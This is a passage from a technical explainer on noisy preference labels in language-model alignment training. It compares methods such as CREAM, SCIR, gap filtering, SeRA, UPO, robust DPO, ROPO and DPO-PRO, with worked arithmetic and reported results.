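The models' scores could therefore be used to find a group of pairs in which most labels were probably wrong. Disagreement among the scores was less useful because it was greatest at both ends of the ranking, including among pairs with clearly correct labels. In one pair that the team considered mislabelled, the average score was −5.86 with a standard deviation of only 0.75, so the models consistently scored the pair against its label.

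The team then divided the training data into ten groups by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than random guessing, the next two were close to chance, and the rest were useful. Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups made those pairs useful for training. When the team trained on the whole dataset with the suspect labels reversed, the reward model overfitted less, and reinforcement learning with it was more stable. The resulting language model's answers improved more on harmful requests than on ordinary ones.

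Gao, Li and colleagues had no such success when they reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of their pairs, possibly because that group was too large. In Anthropic's data, the labels on about 20% of the pairs were mostly wrong, but those on the next 20% were close to random, so reversing them would achieve nothing.

The method depends on the reward models not memorising their training labels, because a model that had memorised a wrong label would give the mislabelled pair a positive preference strength. The main models went through the data only once, which limits this risk.

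For self-made pairs, a vote like this could catch the judge's random mistakes, because those mistakes contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, but it would be much worse at catching bias. If a judge consistently prefers long responses, all ten reward models will learn that preference from its labels and agree with the biased labels. Training the models on the same data in different orders also gives them little chance to develop different biases.

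### CREAM: comparing a model with its earlier self

CREAM is a way to check agreement without any outside model. Self-rewarding training produces a new model every round, so Wang and colleagues had the current and previous models rank the same responses and used their agreement to decide how strongly to trust the labels. Each round works as follows:

1. The current model writes five responses to each prompt and ranks them by implicit reward.
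2. The previous model ranks the same five responses.
3. For each prompt, the method calculates Kendall's tau, a measure of how similar two rankings are. Five responses form ten pairs, and $\tau$ is the number of pairs that both models order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by ten.
4. It converts $\tau$ to a consistency rate, $(\tau+1)/2$, and averages this over all prompts to get a single number, $C$.
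5. It pairs the current model's highest-ranked response with its lowest-ranked one and trains on both possible labels, giving the original label weight $C$ and the reversed label weight $1-C$.

Suppose the current model ranks five responses A, B, C, D, E and the previous model ranks them B, A, C, E, D. They agree on eight of the ten pairs, so $\tau=0.6$ and the consistency rate is 0.8. If that were also the average over all prompts, the loss for each pair would be

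$$L=-0.8\log\sigma(d)-0.2\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is the expected loss from a dataset with 20% of its labels flipped, and it is lowest at $d=1.39$. CREAM therefore uses disagreement between the two models to estimate the flip rate, and keeps the model from becoming more certain than that estimate justifies.

The table shows average accuracy on the five sets of questions from the earlier comparison, after two rounds of preference training:

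| Method | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training (M1) | 80.24% | 49.35% |
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.71% | 40.08% |
| Same loss, with $C$ set by hand | 81.29% | 49.95% |
| CREAM | 83.37% | 50.51% |
| Labels from an outside reward model | 82.12% | 59.35% |

CREAM did much better than plain self-rewarding with both models. With Llama-2, its main benefit was preventing a collapse, since the final accuracy was only about one point above the initial accuracy. With Llama-3, it also did better than using outside labels. Llama-3 stayed stable for longer with CREAM, and its accuracy after five rounds was 82.73%, about 14 points higher than with plain self-rewarding.

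For Llama-2, a hand-chosen value of $C$ gave nearly all of the benefit, so softening the labels seems to have mattered more than measuring agreement. For Llama-3, using the measured value added another two points.

CREAM also doesn't seem to work by spotting individual wrong labels. Wang and colleagues gave each prompt its own consistency rate, so that the model would learn less from prompts where the rankings disagreed. This lowered Llama-3's accuracy from 83.37% to 82.24%. They suggest that a rate based on five responses is too noisy, which is plausible because five responses give only ten comparisons.

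Ordinary ensembles did worse in the same setting. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of the model with different learning rates and combined their rewards. Ranking by the average reward gave 81.34%, and ranking by the lowest of the three gave 80.98%. The three models shared a starting point and training data, so they probably made mostly the same errors.

The first round is puzzling. Wang and colleagues report an average $C$ of 0.39 for it, which gives the reversed label more weight than the original. Taken literally, the method trained Llama-3 slightly toward the responses it had ranked last, and its accuracy still rose by 1.5 points. (Another table in the paper gives 0.73 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the true value is unclear.)

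A low value wouldn't be surprising in the first round, because the two rankings are based on different quantities. The previous model has no implicit reward yet, so the method uses its raw probability to rank the responses. The current model's implicit reward is its own log-probability minus the previous model's. A response with a high probability under the previous model therefore tends to rank high on one list and low on the other, regardless of its quality.

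### Why agreement with an earlier self isn't accuracy

Successive models agreed more with CREAM than with plain self-rewarding. In the first comparison, they picked the same best and worst responses for 19% of prompts, compared with 3% for plain self-rewarding. In the next comparison, CREAM's models did so for 59% of prompts, with a consistency rate of 0.92. But their accuracy at ranking pairs never exceeded 70%.

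A little arithmetic shows how little such agreement can mean. Suppose two models each order 70% of pairs correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 58% of pairs, and 84% of the shared verdicts would be right. Now suppose they agree on 92% of pairs. They disagree on 8%, and on each of those pairs exactly one of them is wrong. Each model is wrong on 30% of all pairs, so they must both be wrong on

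$$\frac{30\%+30\%-8\%}{2}=26\%$$

Of the pairs on which they agree, 66 out of 92 are right, or 72%. Checking agreement has raised accuracy by only two points. (Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and consistency on different data, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for CREAM.)

High agreement is expected from this training because each model learns from its predecessor's rankings. If a model stopped learning, its rankings would match its predecessor's perfectly. As agreement grows, $C$ rises toward 1 and the method gives the labels more weight, even if the models agree only because they make the same mistakes. In the longer run, CREAM's accuracy peaked after three rounds and then declined slowly, although the average consistency rate stayed above 0.8.

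An outside comparison model's errors should be more independent of the model's own than those of an earlier version of the model. Wang and colleagues tested this for one round by comparing the model's rankings with those of an outside reward model. Llama-2's average accuracy was about 1.3 points higher than when the earlier version was used, while Llama-3's was about the same.

### Comparing a model's two ways of scoring

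After a round of DPO, a model can rank its own responses either by judging them when prompted or by its implicit reward. Zhou and colleagues found that in plain self-rewarding with Mistral-7B, the two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

If one scorer is right with probability $a$ and the other with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

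$$\frac{1+(2a-1)(2b-1)}{2}$$

This equals 50% only if at least one of them is guessing. That fits the separate finding that this model's judge did no better than chance on RewardBench.

The disagreement was almost as common on pairs from the previous round, which the model had already trained on. Zhou and colleagues point out that the implicit reward usually reproduces the labels on pairs used in training. Those labels came from the previous round's judge, so the current judge's labels apparently differed from them about half the time.

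Their method, SCIR (self-consistent internal rewards), is designed to make the two scorers agree. Each round starts with 4,000 unlabelled pairs, each made of two responses chosen at random from four. At every training step, the model compares the two responses as a judge, using two prompts and both orders of presentation. SCIR averages the four resulting probabilities and compares the average with the preference given by the implicit reward. It applies DPO only if both favour the same response. Because SCIR recalculates the labels during training, a pair can gain, lose or change its label as the model improves.

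A second loss increases agreement between the two scorers. When one is more than 70% confident, the loss moves the other's prediction toward it. On its own, this loss could lead both scorers to predict 50%, which would be perfect agreement but useless, so another term rewards confident predictions. The method also penalises length in the later rounds.

The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 before and after three rounds:

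| Source of labels | Mistral-7B | Instruction-tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.7% → 10.7% | 23.5% → 24.0% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% → 14.2% | not tested |
| Outside reward model | 10.2% → 15.9% | not tested |
| SCIR | 10.8% → 24.9% | 22.1% → 35.0% |

These are large gains, and longer responses don't easily explain them. For the instruction-tuned model, SCIR's responses averaged 2,161 characters at the end, compared with 2,871 for the plain method.

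It's harder to say how much of the gain comes from checking agreement. The plain method scored each response separately on a 5-point scale, while SCIR compared responses directly using several prompts, which should produce better labels even without a second scorer. Zhou and colleagues didn't test that kind of judge alone, but they did repeat Mistral-7B's last round with parts of the method removed. The full method raised the win rate from 18.5% to 24.9%. The win rate reached 22.7% without the loss that pulls the scorers together, 22.4% with that loss but without the agreement-filtered DPO, and 23.8% with a single judging prompt. Each part helped, but none accounted for most of the improvement.

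The evidence that agreement goes with accuracy is better for SCIR than for CREAM. On RewardBench, verdicts shared by the judge and the implicit reward were more accurate than either scorer's verdicts overall. With the instruction-tuned model, the accuracy of these shared verdicts rose from round to round under SCIR and fell under the plain method. Two scorers that work differently may share fewer errors than two versions of the same scorer.

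The benefit still depends on both scorers being better than chance. If one is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, with independent errors, they agree on 54% of pairs and are right on 78% of those. If the weaker one is guessing, the check discards half the pairs and accuracy stays at 70%.

SCIR used random pairs and still beat methods that paired the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored. That doesn't show that random pairs are better, because the labelling also differed. An agreement check probably keeps a larger share of pairs in which one response is much better, since two imperfect scorers are more likely to agree on them. Zhou and colleagues didn't try the check on best-and-worst pairs, where it would presumably discard fewer pairs and have fewer random errors to catch.

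## Filtering out doubtful pairs or trusting them less

A developer who suspects that a pair has the wrong label can drop the pair, or keep it and give it less influence on training. Dropping it prevents any harm from a wrong label, but loses useful information if the label was right, and sometimes removes the only example of a certain kind of request. Keeping suspect pairs at a lower weight leaves some wrong labels in the data, and the developer has to choose the weight.

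Suppose several independent labels bear on the same question, such as whether a friendly tone is better than a formal one, and each label is right with some probability $a$. The best way to combine them is a vote in which each label has weight $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. A label that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one that is right half the time gets 0. Dropping the 60% labels therefore loses fairly little unless there are a lot of them. Correct weighting can't do worse than dropping labels in this setting, but it requires knowing $a$ for each pair, which developers almost never do.

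### A minimum score gap

The simplest filter drops every pair whose score gap is below some minimum. In the model with normal errors and $s=1$, its effect on random pairs has a very simple form. If the developer keeps the share $k$ of pairs with the widest gaps, label accuracy is

$$1-\frac{k}{4}$$

Keeping all the pairs gives 75%, keeping half gives 87.5%, and keeping a tenth gives 97.5%.

For the same number of scored responses, choosing the best and worst gives slightly more accurate pairs than filtering random pairs by score gap. A filter that keeps half of the random pairs uses four scored responses per surviving pair, and the best and worst of four are in the right order 89% of the time. Choosing the best and worst also yields a pair for every prompt, while a gap filter drops prompts whose responses scored alike. However, a filter works on existing data, and a developer can also apply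 one after choosing the best and worst, as Pace and colleagues did when they kept only their labeller's most confident pairs.

When the labels already exist, a second scorer can supply the gap, which is negative if that scorer disagrees with the label. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) calculated two gaps for each pair. They took the external gap from Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the implicit gap from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. The two gaps were only weakly correlated, and some pairs with a large positive implicit gap had a strongly negative external one.

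To combine the gaps, Deng and colleagues converted each one to a rough probability that the label is right. They cut off extreme values and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. They then merged the two probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with the formula

$$P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two values of 80% combine to 94%, while 95% and 20% combine to 83%, so a pair ranks highest when both scorers support its label. The formula assumes that the scorers' errors are independent. Choosing pairs depends only on their ranking, so it doesn't matter that the rescaled values aren't real probability estimates.

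In the first set of tests, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways, and GPT-4 judged the results:

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Widest external gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Widest implicit gaps | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
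| Both gaps combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

Used alone, the external gap did slightly worse than random selection on dialogue, and the implicit gap did much worse on summaries. Combining the two gaps gave the only filter that didn't do badly on any dataset.

Combining the two gaps helped less on AlpacaEval 2. With 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and 10% of the pairs, the combined filter raised the length-corrected win rate by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on all the pairs, but by only 0.2 to 1.3 points over filtering by the better of the two gaps alone.

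Deng and colleagues also tried the filter on top of best-and-worst selection. In each of three rounds, the model answered 20,000 prompts and a reward model picked the best and worst response to each. Training on the 5,000 pairs that ranked highest on the combined measure gave a final length-corrected win rate of 48.5%, compared with 44.5% for training on all 20,000. For a model that started without instruction tuning, the rates were 32.3% and 29.0%. The smaller dataset alone probably doesn't explain the gain. They didn't test 5,000 random pairs, but in their single-round tests a random tenth of the data never beat the full set on length-corrected win rate. More likely, the filter helped because many of the best-and-worst pairs were still doubtful. A second reward model, about as accurate on RewardBench, often gave similar scores to the two responses that the first had picked as extremes.

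### Filtering without an outside scorer

*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) instead relied on the model being trained. After one round of ordinary DPO on an existing dataset, the researchers calculated the implicit reward gap for every pair and kept the 70% with the widest gaps in favour of the label. To replace the other 30%, they generated several new responses per prompt with the model and paired the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. They again kept the pairs with the widest gaps, trained on the mixture, and repeated the process once more.

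Claude 3 compared each trained model's answers to AlpacaEval questions with those of the model it started from. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, had a win rate of 74.2% with SeRA and 64.5% with repeated DPO alone. The larger Mistral-7B had a win rate of 86.9% with SeRA and 89.0% with repeated DPO alone, but adding many more self-generated pairs raised the SeRA figure to 92.7%.

In two further tests with TinyLlama, the filter and the self-made pairs each helped a little. On Anthropic's dialogue data, repeated DPO won 63.0% of comparisons. The filter alone raised this to 65.4%, and adding the self-made pairs raised it to 66.1%. On Reddit summaries, the corresponding figures were 59.6%, 61.0% and 62.7%.

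Besides a wide gap, a stable verdict from the scorer may indicate a reliable label. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes UPO, which measures how much the verdict changes when parts of the scorer are switched off. The scorer, called the estimator, reads a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that the first response is better. Dropout, used to train many neural networks, switches off random units at each training step. Developers normally disable it after training, but UPO leaves it on and runs the estimator ten times with different units off each time, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout.

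Let $p_1,\dots,p_{10}$ be the ten probabilities and $\bar p$ their average. UPO calculates

$$B=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}H(p_t)$$

where $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy, which is largest at 50%. If five runs give 90% and five give 10%, $B$ is 0.37. If all ten give 90%, $B$ is zero. UPO then samples training pairs, favouring those with low $B$. The measure has an odd feature: $B$ is also zero if all ten runs give 50%. It detects unstable verdicts, so a pair that the estimator consistently calls a toss-up counts as reliable.

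Starting from Zephyr-7B, UPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 13.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.1% for DPO on the original data alone. Without the estimator, the same procedure reached 10.8%, so filtering accounts for more than half of the gain. UPO also softens the labels of uncertain pairs, which added only 0.3 points. The printed formula for this step gives the reversed label at least half the weight, which is probably a misprint. On school maths, UPO scored 88.9%, compared with 88.5% for the method it built on.

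Wang and colleagues also measured label noise directly on three sets of 200 pairs with known answers. They report that UPO's noise rate was more than 20% below that of random pairs, but only about 3% below that of pairs with the largest reward gap. Choosing the best and worst responses would therefore achieve most of the reduction without a second model or ten runs per pair.

### Confident mistakes

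A filter based on a scorer's confidence can't catch that scorer's confident mistakes. If the estimator ranks the longer response higher in all ten runs, $B$ is close to zero and the pair passes. An implicit reward that strongly favours long responses also produces a wide gap.

Filtering can make systematic errors a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose 20% of a judge's labels are wrong, 15% because of random error on close pairs and 5% because of a strong bias toward length. A filter drops half the pairs, including every pair with a random error but none of those mislabelled because of length bias. The flip rate falls from 20% to 10%, but all the remaining errors favour longer responses.

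A model's own confidence is more useful when the labels come from another source. A strongly negative gap may then indicate a label that is inconsistent with the rest of the data, as in the vote among ten reward models. SeRA's filter can catch such labels in the original dataset but not in self-made pairs, where the implicit reward also determines the label and the gap is therefore never negative.

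Ko and colleagues recognise this risk and average the implicit rewards from the two latest rounds, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. This changed few of the selected pairs. Even separate models may not add much independent evidence. When TinyLlama, Pythia and Mistral each selected 70% of the same dataset, the overlap between any two selections (the pairs in both, divided by the pairs in either) was at least 0.83. Random selections would overlap by 0.54. The models may have found the same bad labels or learned the same biases from the same data.

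### Changing the loss instead of the data

The alternative to filtering is a loss that allows for wrong labels. Write $L(d)=-\log\sigma(d)$ for the DPO loss, where $d$ is again the implicit reward of the response marked as chosen minus that of the other. Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO, assumes a flip rate $\varepsilon$ and trains on both possible labels:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,L(d)+\varepsilon\,L(-d)$$

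This is the loss that CREAM uses, with $\varepsilon$ set to one minus the consistency rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose subtracting the reversed label instead of adding it:

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(d)-\varepsilon\,L(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The subtraction makes the loss correct on average, though it looks strange for a single pair. In the earlier example, the model already gives the better response an implicit reward 2.2 higher, and the flip rate is 20%. The ordinary loss with a correct label is 0.105. The robust loss is −0.628 if the label is right and 3.038 if it's wrong. Since 80% of labels are right, the robust loss averages $0.8\times(-0.628)+0.2\times3.038=0.105$, the same as the ordinary loss on clean labels.

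The weights show what this does to training. In the last column, a positive number means that training pushes toward the better response on average:

| Loss | Weight if label is right | Weight if label is wrong | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.10 | – | 0.10 |
| DPO, 20% flipped | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Label smoothing | −0.10 | 0.70 | −0.22 |
| Robust DPO | 0.43 | 1.23 | 0.10 |

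The negative averages for DPO and label smoothing mean that the model is already more certain than it would be at the minimum of either expected loss at this flip rate. Label smoothing on average adds artificial flips to the real ones, so its expected loss is lowest at a reward difference of 0.75, compared with 1.39 for DPO. But it limits memorising, because the loss on any single pair stops falling once the reward difference reaches 1.39. Robust DPO matches the clean average by pushing harder on every pair, including the mislabelled ones. Its loss on a single pair has no minimum, so it could make memorising worse.

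Correcting the average also doesn't restore the information lost to flipped labels. Under simplifying assumptions about the model, Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean data, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

Both methods require a value for $\varepsilon$, and robust DPO depends heavily on an accurate one. If the true flip rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the expected loss is the same as for DPO with 12.5% of labels flipped. If the developer assumes more than 20%, the method overcorrects, and the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows. Both methods also assume that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled.

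In a test that met these assumptions, robust DPO did as well as training on clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 continue film reviews, used a sentiment classifier to label the more positive continuation as better, removed the close pairs, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, average sentiment was 0.99 out of 1 both with robust DPO and with clean labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing.

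Robust DPO and label smoothing did less well in other tests. When Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO won 83.2% of comparisons and DPO won 82.7%. Without added flips, robust DPO won 87.0%, DPO 90.6% and label smoothing 76.3%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) compared each method's summaries with DPO's after flipping 20% of labels. Robust DPO won 45%, lost 13% and tied the rest, while label smoothing won 14% and lost 36%. Robust DPO seems to help when there are many random flips, but label smoothing often does worse than no correction.

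### Alternating between training and filtering

ROPO, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, combines a tolerant loss with a filter. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{ROPO}}=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[L(d)+\alpha\,\sigma(-d)\Big]$$

with $\alpha=14$ in the main experiments. The added term, $\sigma(-d)$, is the probability that the model gives to the reversed label. It can't exceed 1, so it hardly changes once the model strongly contradicts a label. In the example above, a right label gets a weight of 0.34 and a wrong one 0.54. The wrong label therefore pushes 1.6 times as hard as the right one, compared with nine times under DPO.

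The method then alternates between training and filtering:

1. Train the model on the current pairs with the tolerant loss.
2. Rank the pairs by loss and set aside the 20% with the highest loss, since these labels contradict the model most.
3. For each prompt set aside, sample new responses. Pair them with the original responses, always marking the original as better, and add the pair with the lowest loss to the data.
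4. Train again on the resulting set.

The tolerant loss makes the filter more accurate. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2 on summaries with flipped labels, 60% of the pairs that a filter based on the ROPO loss would remove had wrong labels, compared with 34% for one based on the DPO loss. The DPO-based filter works poorly because DPO gradually fits the wrong labels too.

With 40% of labels flipped, Mistral won 87.7% of comparisons on UltraFeedback, five points more than with DPO. The tolerant loss alone added 3.7 points and filtering added another 1.7, while the new pairs lowered the win rate by 0.4. With no added flips, the tolerant loss lowered the win rate by 1.4 points and the new pairs raised it by 1.6.

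The gains on summaries were far larger, but noise may not be the main reason. At a 40% flip rate, Llama-2 won 79.2% of comparisons with ROPO and 35.2% with DPO, but ROPO also led by 78.8% to 56.8% with no added flips. Liang and colleagues conclude that the original data were noisy. Another possible explanation is step 3, which teaches the model to prefer the dataset's summaries to its own. The test compared the model's summaries with the chosen ones in that dataset, so learning to imitate them would help it win.

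ROPO doesn't need an exact flip rate, but the developer has to set the share of pairs to remove, and setting it too high discards good data. Step 3 also assumes that the original responses are better than anything the model now writes. This is a poor assumption for self-generated pairs, because their original responses came from an earlier version of the same model.

### Using the judge's doubt

A hard label records which response the judge preferred but not how sure the judge was. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which instead uses a probability $q$ that the first response is better. A developer can get $q$ by asking a judge several times and counting the votes, or by putting the difference between a reward model's two scores into the Bradley-Terry formula.

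DPO-PRO treats $q$ itself as uncertain. It allows the true probability to lie anywhere within

$$q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

and trains on the end of this range that gives the higher loss, which is the end that contradicts the model more. The developer chooses $\rho$. With $\rho=0.1$ and $q=0.8$, the range runs from 0.67 to 0.93. If the model already prefers the first response, training uses 0.67 and so discourages overconfidence. When $q$ is exactly 0 or 1, the range has no width and the method is the same as DPO. A judge that picks the longer response ten times out of ten would therefore get no correction.

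Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on a public-health task. A Llama 3 model wrote rules for choosing who in a maternal health programme should get phone calls, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences by judging each pair of rules ten times. With the original preferences, plain DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. After the researchers reversed each preference with 30% probability, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%.

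It makes sense that plain DPO wins on clean labels, since trusting labels less hurts when they are right. The rise from 35.3% to 63.9% is harder to believe, because randomly reversing labels adds no information. Chance or some detail of the setup probably affected at least one of these figures.

The results on UltraFeedback were also mixed. At 30% noise, DPO beat every version of DPO-PRO on all three measures. DPO-PRO did better at 60% noise, but at that level more than half the labels are reversed, so a method can score higher by learning less from them.

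### Learned weights and a few clean labels

A developer can train a small network to produce the weights instead of choosing a formula for them. Qu and colleagues give this network the difference and the sum of the two implicit rewards in each pair, and it outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Training the network is difficult because the developer doesn't know which labels are right.

Their solution trains the network on consistency, so it needs no clean labels. They reword a prompt by translating it into Chinese and back, assuming that rewording shouldn't change which response is better. At each step, they make a trial update to the language model with the current weights. They then take the pairs on which the updated model is at least 60% confident and check whether it keeps the same preference for the reworded prompt. The network learns weights that make these preferences more consistent.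 However, a model with a length bias could be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

They compared the method with two alternatives. One trained the same network on a small set of clean preference pairs, so that it learned weights that improve performance on labels known to be right. The other used a fixed weight, $\sigma(d)$, which is low when the model contradicts the label. The table shows how far each method led ordinary DPO, measured as the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

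| Task and flip rate | Learned, no clean labels | Learned, some clean labels | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 47.6 | 41.4 | 44.3 |
| Summaries, 30% | 52.6 | 52.4 | 53.0 |
| Summaries, 40% | 49.5 | 52.9 | 36.5 |
| Dialogue, 20% | 44.9 | 41.0 | 45.0 |
| Dialogue, 30% | 60.8 | 59.0 | 49.4 |
| Dialogue, 40% | 24.0 | 22.9 | 20.0 |

The fixed weight did about as well as the learned ones in half of these tests. That isn't surprising, because multiplying DPO's weight $\sigma(-d)$ by $\sigma(d)$ gives the same gradient weight as ROPO's added term. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving less weight to pairs that the model strongly contradicts.

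The network learned to recognise many of the flipped labels. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for right labels and 0.33 for wrong ones. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished right labels from wrong ones.

Clean labels clearly helped in only one case, summaries with 40% of labels flipped. Qu and colleagues suggest that a small clean set may not represent the whole dataset. Random flips may also be easy to detect without clean labels. Clean labels should help more against a consistent bias, which this experiment didn't include.

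### Artificial flips and real errors

Nearly all tests of noise-tolerant losses and learned weights reverse labels at random, but a judge errs mainly on close pairs or in the direction of its biases. The methods probably do better in these tests than they would on a judge's real errors, because many randomly reversed labels are on pairs where one response is obviously better, which makes them easy to spot. A mistake caused by the judge's bias is hard to detect from the loss if the trained model comes to share that bias.

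Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, show how much the kind of error matters. They trained models on rankings of four responses and damaged the rankings in two ways. One swapped the two neighbours with the closest scores, as a judge might. The other moved a lower-ranked response to the top. They then measured how well the trained model's rankings matched clean ones, using Kendall's tau. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with an ordinary ranking loss, the results were as follows:

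| Damage to the training rankings | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| None | 0.362 |
| Near-ties swapped in 40% | 0.348 |
| Near-ties swapped in all | 0.322 |
| Wrong response on top in 40% | 0.321 |
| Wrong response on top in all | 0.103 |

Swapping two nearly tied responses in every ranking did no more harm than putting the wrong response on top in 40% of rankings. If a judge mostly makes mistakes on near-ties, a developer may gain little from a noise-tolerant loss.

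Wu and colleagues propose a loss that gives a small weight $\rho$ to the ranking that most contradicts the model, which is the model's order reversed. With $\rho=0.05$, tau fell from 0.362 to 0.347 on undamaged rankings and rose from 0.103 to 0.146 in the worst case. For a single pair, this loss is the same as label smoothing when the model agrees with the label and DPO when it disagrees.

Wu and colleagues also ran a test with no artificial errors, in which the model wrote four responses per prompt and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 preferred the trained Qwen model's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 23.8% of the time with the ordinary loss, and 24.2%, 28.9% and 25.8% of the time with $\rho$ set to 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. This is some evidence that tolerance helps with a reward model's real mistakes, but the gain depends on choosing $\rho$ well, and the uneven pattern suggests that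 chance played a part.

A developer can also measure the real errors by having people label a small random sample. With 200 checked pairs, an estimated flip rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, which is precise enough to rule out badly wrong settings for robust DPO. The sample can reveal a bias as well. In the earlier example, the judge mislabels 70% of the pairs in which the better response is much shorter, which are a sixth of the data, and 10% of the rest. If the better response is much longer in another sixth of pairs, about 53 of the 200 labels would favour a much longer response, and about 23 of those would be wrong.

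Dropping all such pairs would remove many errors. But among pairs with a large difference in length, only labels that favour the shorter response would remain, and the model could learn that shorter is better. Keeping such pairs at a quarter of their normal weight would balance the labels that favour longer and shorter responses.
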